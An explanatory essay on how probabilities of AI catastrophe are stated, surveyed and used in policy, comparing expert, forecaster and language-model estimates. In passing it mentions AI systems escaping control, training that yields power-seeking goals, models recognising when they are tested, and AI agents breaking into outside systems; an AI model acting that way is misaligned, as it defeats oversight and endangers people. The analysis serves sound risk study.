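# Should published probabilities of AI catastrophe be required to show their models?

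## What a published probability of AI catastrophe says and leaves out

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social platform X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. Researchers, company leaders and forecasting panels have published such estimates for years. A person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is informally called p(doom), and people usually quote it without defining the event or the date. Depending on the threshold used, a catastrophe may mean the death of 10% of humanity or the death of everyone. The dispute is over whether people who publish these probabilities should have to show how they reached them.

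Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but he did not give a probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members of Congress to take note of them.

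Hubinger gave some reasons for his number. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its developers intend, and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up post quoted in FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, and he thought this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. A reader of both posts therefore knew the event, the deadline and the suspected cause, but not how probable Hubinger thought it was that superintelligence would arrive by 2036, that it would escape control if it did, or that it would then kill everyone. "More than 10%" also has no upper end, so it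 could mean 11% or 90%.

Hubinger had explained the worry at more length ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a public version of a memo for Anthropic staff. At the start of 2024 he had named three ways in which training might produce a model with the wrong goals, and had given each a chance of being catastrophic:

- 5–10% for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text;
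- 10–15% for later training by reward, which might bring out a harmful persona;
- 20–25% for heavy reward training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where gathering resources and power pays.

The essay gives no date for these outcomes and no rule for combining them. If the two smaller dangers arose only where the largest did, the total would be 20–25%. If the three were independent, it would be about 32–43%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 35–50%. A "catastrophic" training problem also might not kill everyone, so a reader cannot derive the September 2026 figure of 10% from any of these totals.

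### A degree of belief stated as a number

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief stated as a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often fires occur in records of many houses, but no such record exists for civilisations that built superintelligence.

One way to interpret such a number is to compare it with a lottery in which drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 would cause the same disaster. A person whose probability is 10% would be indifferent between living through the next decade of AI and drawing once from an urn with ten red balls. They would prefer the urn if it had five red balls, and the decade if it had twenty. The comparison doesn't require anything to happen more than once, so a one-off event can have a probability in this sense. People already reason this way about a particular election or a particular patient's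 operation.

The rules of probability then limit what else the person can consistently say. They cannot think extinction more probable than the death of at least 10% of humanity, because extinction is one way that can happen. New evidence also has to change their number by a definite amount. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the person then sees evidence that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, their odds become 3 to 9, which is 25%.

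Consistency is a weak test, though, because a person who says 0.1% and a person who says 90% can both pass it. Estimates in circulation are about that far apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers can check an election forecaster's many past forecasts against results, but extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to check the forecasts.

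On this basis, the software engineer Jake Gold objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that lay readers who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading company assume it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. He argued that these figures are instead "built mostly from priors and judgment" (priors being what a person believed before the evidence came in). Gold grants that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs. He is right about where the numbers start, but he goes too far in denying that observation plays any part. Hubinger's essay lowers the first of the three ranges from 5–10% to 1–5% because models trained purely to predict text had grown much larger without becoming agents with aims of their own.

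Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gave CNN a probability of 10–20% in August 2026 and said, as Scribner reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a month later that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". The two remarks are compatible, because a guess can be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell that it is a guess.

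### The same number for different questions

Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. One person's probability can vary widely between these definitions. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. The two figures must overlap, since they add up to 110%. If the 85% includes every case of extinction, the professor gives 60% to a future in which people are alive but no longer in charge. The professor could honestly give either 25% or 85% as a p(doom). Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI,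 gave perhaps as much as 50% for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and 10–20% for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives more careful definitions. It separates extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future but may live in material comfort. The term existential catastrophe covers extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Some forecasting panels use a threshold of 10% of humanity dead, or more than 800 million people. This differs from existential catastrophe because the survivors might recover, and because disempowerment might kill nobody.

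News reports tend to obscure these differences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hinton's 10–20% for extinction beside the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase doesn't specify how bad the outcome must be, so the two figures are not estimates of the same thing, although they look that way side by side.

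A published probability also depends on which causes it covers. One that includes both AI systems escaping control and terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon should be higher than one that includes only the first, but people do not reliably answer that way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI advances in general, and 10% when the question named loss of control. When a speaker doesn't name the cause, critics assume one. The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger to mean agents built on language models that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he proposed that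 companies stop building that one kind of system. Hubinger's follow-up post was about a different system, self-improving superintelligence, which Newport does not believe such agents can become on their own.

The probability of catastrophe depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of about 1.05% a year gives 10% over ten years and roughly 54% by the end of the century. Few people think the risk is constant. Many expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, in which case how much of it falls within a ten-year window depends on when superintelligence arrives.

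That leads to the condition most often missing. The main worry is about AI that does not exist yet, so a probability of AI catastrophe usually has another probability inside it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that somebody builds advanced AI by a certain date, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance if they do not. The overall probability is then

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

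or 10%. The 20% is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. The forecaster could publish either figure and be telling the truth, and two people who quote 20% and 10% may agree about everything. Two people who both quote 10% may agree about very little. One might be sure that advanced AI is coming and think it 90% safe, while the other sees only one chance in ten that anyone will ever build it and expects it to be fatal. News that AI research is speeding up should alarm the second person and hardly touch the first.

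A forecaster also has to assume something about how society will respond. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped Hubinger's "more than" and added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated. If there is an even chance of proper safeguards, and they remove the risk entirely, a 10% risk without them is 5% overall. A forecaster can state this assumption briefly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowing down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His forecast includes an event, a date and a condition, but it is about capability, so anyone who wants a probability of catastrophe from it must still estimate what such a system would do.

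### Five levels of disclosure

Five levels are enough to distinguish how much people publish along with a probability. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What the person publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare number | A percentage | Repeat it |
| 2. Defined question | The event and its threshold, the date, the cause, the conditions | Compare it with other answers to the same question |
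| 3. Stated reasons | The arguments and evidence, in words | Dispute the reasons |
| 4. Steps with inputs and weights | The stages of the argument, a number for each, and the share each scenario has in the total | Dispute a particular number |
| 5. Recomputable model with sensitivity analysis | An explicit model, with the rules for combining the inputs, and a test of how far the result moves when one input changes | Recompute the result and see which inputs matter most |

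Elon Musk's p(doom), which the press quotes as around 20%, is a bare number. The anonymous professor's two figures each have an event and a date, which nearly meets the second level. Hubinger's September posts give reasons, which belong to the third level, but they don't state the question's conditions. The 2025 essay partly reaches the fourth level.

The forecaster with the 50% and the 20% could reach the fifth level in a few lines. Raising only the chance that somebody builds advanced AI, from 50% to 80%, increases the result from 10% to 16%. Raising only the chance of catastrophe given advanced AI, from 20% to 40%, increases it from 10% to 20%. A critic would then know how much each disagreement changes the result. But the inputs might still be guesses. The levels measure how much a reader can check, and a fully recomputable model can still be wrong. Some useful work also falls outside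 the scale. Sienicki and Sienicki define their endpoints and trace the routes to them without estimating a probability.

### What "required" could mean

A requirement might be a legal duty that a legislature or regulator imposes and can punish people for breaching. Securities law is the closest current example. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in September 2026, and Nolan points out that each would have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus that American regulators require. That duty applies to the company, so it does not require an employee who posts a percentage on X to explain it.

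Under a publisher's rule, a journal, newspaper or forecasting site can refuse to print a probability that lacks a definition or a method, but the author can take it elsewhere. A government can also require disclosure for any evidence it uses, so that officials give no weight to a number whose steps they cannot inspect, though its author remains free to publish it. Under a professional norm, researchers expect reasons from one another, and those who leave them out lose standing. Someone can consistently favour the norm and oppose a law requiring disclosure, and the level of disclosure that is reasonable to ask of a company's formal risk report may be absurd for a remark in an interview.

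Supporters of a requirement want anyone who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe to publish the reasoning behind it. Defenders of free judgement want experts to be able to say what they believe and explain as much or as little as they choose, because a duty to explain could stop them from giving an honest warning. Gold and others oppose headline numbers, meaning single probabilities quoted without their definition, reasoning or range. They want AI researchers to describe what could go wrong without giving a percentage.

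## How the numbers in circulation are produced

Unlike Hubinger, who volunteered his number, Dario Amodei gave his best-known one in answer to a question. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not name an event, a date or a method. Because the two figures add up to 100%, he seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad, with no mixed outcomes. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given his estimate as 10–25%. A reader can't tell whether he had become more worried or had just stopped mentioning the lower end.

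Other people then fill in what the speaker left out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and cited an Axios report. Axios had explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which may be where "extinction" came from. But the Axios report does not quote Amodei using that word or mention a period of decades. Busy journalists and legislators can make the same mistake, since even an institute that runs forecasting panels and defines its own questions with great care made it.

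Hinton's 10–20% has had a similar history. Axios reported it as the chance of extinction, and TechSpot as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from people. In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted 10–20% to allow for the opinions of people who thought the risk was lower. His published number is therefore an informal average, with weights that only he knows. The campaign group PauseAI collects such figures in its *List of p(doom) values* and warns that they are hard to compare. These figures are bare numbers, the lowest of the five levels of disclosure.

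### Surveys of researchers and audiences

The survey figure that people quote most often is 5%. In October 2023, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation offered payment and did not mention risk. About 15% took part, or 2,778 researchers. Each was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species:

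- The general version asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause this. It had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- Another version asked about the same outcome arising because people could not control advanced AI. It had 661 answers, with a median of 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.
- The last version was the general one with a limit of 100 years. It had 655 answers, with a median of 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

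As in the 2022 survey, the median was higher when the question named loss of control, although that is only one possible cause of catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves. Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%, which could mean that researchers expect nearly all the risk to fall within that period, or that many of them paid little attention to the limit.

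Every respondent was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. If wording did not matter, the mean for the worst outcome should have been the higher one, because the question took the arrival of very advanced AI for granted and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably kept some people from giving high numbers.

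The general question also shows how much depends on the choice of average. Suppose ten people give these answers:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median, the midpoint of the list, is 5%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by ten, is 16.3%. If the last person moves from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to 19.3% and the median stays at 5%. The real survey had similar results, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. From the same 1,321 answers, a journalist could accurately write either that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance or that AI researchers on average see a chance of about one in six. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% the "average estimate", which many readers will take to be the mean. The median describes a typical respondent, and extreme answers barely affect it. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so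 a worried minority can raise it substantially. There are good reasons for using either, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how far apart the respondents were.

Critics have focused on who answered the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and some researchers suspected that funders' worries about AI had influenced the framing.

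Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the charge of selection bias in her *FAQ* (2025). About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have left in protest at the extinction questions. She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is good evidence that the median didn't come from people strongly worried about AI, but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends on the high answers. The comparison also can't detect an effect of the question's framing, since everyone saw it.

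Grace and her colleagues have published all the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute the 5% or calculate a different average. The individual answers cannot be recomputed, because respondents did not have to show how they reached them. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. The general question has no date, so it falls just short of the second level of disclosure, a defined question. Grace also concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

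A different group can give very different answers to nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the general question for people attending a talk at Harvard. Soares himself gave the talk, presenting the case of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him on stage. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. The median was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range after it.

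The gap between 5% and 40–60% has at least four possible causes. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Their question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", but the researchers' question did not. Audience members picked one of seven ranges, while the researchers typed a number. More than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The surveys do not isolate these effects, so the comparison does not show that the public is ten times as worried as researchers.

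Kestin and Soares summarise the two medians as 50% and 70%, but these are midpoints of the ranges people chose from, so the true median after the event could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The upward shift is clearer, since 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer moved up. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine moved up and none moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up. The event lasted only about an hour, so the newcomers' first answers were evidently not firm, although some may have raised their second answer because they felt the occasion called for it.

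### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend only seconds on a question. To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 forecasters worked on questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the others were experts on the risks. Hadshar explains that they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

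The institute also gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast more accurately, but it could not pay anyone this decade for being right about 2100. It therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most closely scored best. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts. However, the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the group's answer scores well even if that answer is wrong.

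The tournament set exact thresholds. A catastrophe meant that AI caused more than 10% of humans to die within five years, and extinction meant that it reduced the population to below 5,000. These were the medians:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
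| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe is also 5.6 times their own median for extinction. Someone who quotes "the tournament's estimate" without naming the event can therefore change the number as much as someone who switches groups.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains part of the gap between the groups. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because only some participants answered the follow-up.) The experts'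 median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement must be about what such AI would do or how people would respond.

The teams' write-ups contain arguments on that point. Sceptics wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI might need to succeed only once. A reader can dispute these arguments, which puts the tournament at the third level of disclosure. But the write-ups don't show how far a given forecaster's number would fall if, say, the point about remote populations turned out to be right. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even with money on offer for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people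 chosen because they disagreed, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the two sides' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%.

The medians also depend on who took part. The AI medians come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 or 30 AI experts. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' 3% chance of extinction. That interval describes how uncertain the median is for such a small group, not how unsure each expert felt. Readers discussing the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction from AI as one of the world's main problems. They also noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts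 who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That might have raised their median, but nobody measured it.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities. Among AI experts who scored in the top fifth, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, against 12% for all AI experts. That group had only five people, so this is weak evidence that 3% is the better-informed estimate. The scores may also partly reflect familiarity, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known.

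An experiment with members of the public found the largest wording effect in any of these exercises. When people saw examples of very rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction risk were roughly a million times lower than when they answered in percentages. Grace doubts that so large an effect would carry over to AI researchers, and points out that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. That seems right, but nobody has yet published the same test on experts.

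### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a standing panel in repeated waves. Its *Wave 2* report (2025) covers a wave with 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

For the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, with more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years. They answered without any assumption about AI progress and also under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians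 for the scenarios, and its September post gives the unconditional ones:

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A 5% figure quoted from this panel therefore needs the qualifier "by 2100" or "by 2050 if progress is rapid". According to the institute's summary, rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold compared with slow progress. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

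The difference between the rows might seem to reveal how probable the experts think rapid progress is. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities and *w* were the weight on rapid, the 2050 figures would give

(1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 5% = 2%

so *w* would be 25%. The same sum gives 24% with the 2030 figures but 37.5% with those for 2100. One consistent person could not hold all three weights, because whether progress is rapid by 2030 does not depend on which later date the question is about. The calculation fails partly because progress could fall between the two scenarios. It also fails because these are medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. A panel's medians do not have to fit together as one person's beliefs would.

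In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panellists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched the rapid scenario. That is a forecast of how a group will vote, not the probability of the scenario. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that most would choose something else. The institute at first described the result as a probability. Readers could catch the mistake because the institute had published the question, and according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it corrected the report after they objected.

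Estimates in the same wave varied widely with the threshold of harm. The experts' median probability that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage was 62%. Their median probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the same date was 2%. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, so they do not give low probabilities to everything.

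Panellists also gave reasons for their forecasts. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they differed over whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of such reasons from earlier waves. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows. LEAP reaches the third level of disclosure, and its scenarios take it part of the way to the fourth by showing how one important assumption changes the result.

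### Language models as forecasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

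The event is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the global population, with AI as the proximate cause. On 10 September the median probability was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest answer, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%.

With four answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the middle two must add up to 12%. The mean is then

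(1.5% + 12% + 7.5%) ÷ 4 = 5.25%

The mean is lower than the median, unlike in the 2023 survey, because the outlier is low. The choice of models affects the headline figure more than the choice between mean and median. If a model that answered 7% replaced Opus 5 in the top four, the figure would rise even if no model had changed its forecast and nothing had happened in the world. The institute reports the four answers separately, so a reader could notice this.

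In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, on 6 November 2026. He asked each model five times at each reasoning setting, without web access. The median estimate was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question.

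The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may include the survey question and its published results. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A policymaker who cites the agreement of 241 AI models alongside human estimates may be counting some of those estimates twice. AIRO could have the same problem, because a model that searches the web for evidence about AI risk can find LEAP's medians.

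Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, which simple averaging of human opinion does not explain. His fitted estimate for a typical model rises from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Stronger models may estimate the danger more accurately, or developers may train them differently, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

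Kauk's result is the easiest of these to reproduce, because Kauk published the prompt, the raw replies and the code, and another researcher can repeat the whole exercise for a small sum. The 10% is still not an explicit model in the sense of the fifth level, because the step from question to probability happens inside each language model and the published explanation runs to 150 words at most. AIRO's short rationales have the same limit. A language model, like a person, can write a plausible reason next to a number without having used that reason to reach it.

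### What can be compared

The table lists the results in the order in which they appear above. It leaves out the 2100 figures.

| Who answered | Event | Date | Result | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | The number only (level 1) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in the general version | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Questions, anonymised answers, funders (level 2, except for the date) |
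| Harvard audience, 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Median in the 40–60% range before, 60–80% after | Question, ranges, results by familiarity (level 2, except for the date) |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050 | AI experts 0.35%; 5%. Superforecasters 0.01%; 0.73% | Definitions, medians by group, teams' arguments (level 3) |
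| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same threshold | 2030; 2050 | No assumption 0.3%; 2%. Slow 0.08%; 1%. Rapid 1%; 5% | Definitions, scenarios, summaries of reasons (level 3, part of 4) |
| AIRO, four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | Median 0.47%; 6%. Range for 2050: 1.5–7.5% | Each model's answer, short reasons, main sources (level 3) |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | As for the AI researchers | None | Median 10.0%, mean 10.2% | Prompt, raw replies with short reasons, code (level 3, except for the date) |

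The results from Kauk's models and the 2023 researchers concern the same question, so they can be compared. The results from the tournament, LEAP and AIRO can also be compared with one another, because they use almost the same threshold and dates. Those three can't be compared with Amodei's 25% or the researchers' 5%, which concern other events and have no date.

Forecasts can differ even when the question is the same, because different people answered it. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and experts in LEAP gave 2% four years later. This drop, during a period of rapid AI progress, may reflect the change in respondents rather than a fall in concern. The tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists, many of whom may have had links to effective altruism, whereas economists and think-tank staff made up more than half of LEAP's experts in the wave whose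 membership is given above. If LEAP asks the same panellists this question again, the change in their answers will be better evidence of whether expert opinion is changing.

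## How the numbers are used in policy

In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held a forum on the long-term risks of AI and began by asking every participant for their p(doom). According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer later confirmed that p(doom) had come up but would not give his own number. The official text of his remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), contains no probability. In it he asks for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" of what guardrails, if any, would prevent long-term harm.

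Policymakers and campaigners use probabilities of AI catastrophe as a sign that informed people are worried, as a label for someone's outlook, and as an input to cost-benefit analysis. A rough number may be good enough for the first two uses but useless for the third.

### A sign that informed people are worried

Open letters usually express worry without giving a number. The 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, which Schumer's statement mentions, gave no probability. In May of that year, Hinton, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It gave no probability either, so people whose estimates differed tenfold could sign it.

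Hubinger's warning included a number, "more than 10%", and drew attention in Congress. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than the one to earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action. Their proposals included a select committee and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, but House leaders showed no sign of hurrying. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

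It is hard to say how much of this reaction the 10% caused, because Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's statement that AI could kill everyone and a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems were in the news at the same time. Some of the legislation was also already under way. John Thune, who succeeded Schumer as majority leader, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), five days before Hubinger's post.

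Sanders made his case for a ban without giving a probability. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that society should not let companies continue if their own leaders admit to losing control. An earlier letter to the companies, which his office published, quoted their past promises to pause. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill, came closer to giving a number. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Scholz, speaking for himself, as calling existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. That means more than 50% if he had only two outcomes in mind, but it could mean less if he had several.

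In spoken testimony to the Senate, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028. He gave no probability of catastrophe, but he explained why companies might fail to notice that the AI systems doing that research had the wrong goals, citing a recent incident and the growing ability of AI models to recognise when people are testing them.

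Public Citizen and three other groups cited a percentage in a lawsuit they filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) states that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. It then quotes Amodei's 25%, although he did not say that it referred to deaths. It adds that this threat includes a large biological attack, citing a news report from July 2023, more than two years before Amodei gave the 25%.

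The complaint also quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world. It cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which concerns the size of the harm and not its probability. The plaintiffs want to show that the companies knew their products were dangerous, and whether Amodei meant 10% or 25% hardly matters for that purpose. What he meant matters much more for the claim that the odds are "intolerably high", because a judge would need to know which outcome those odds refer to.

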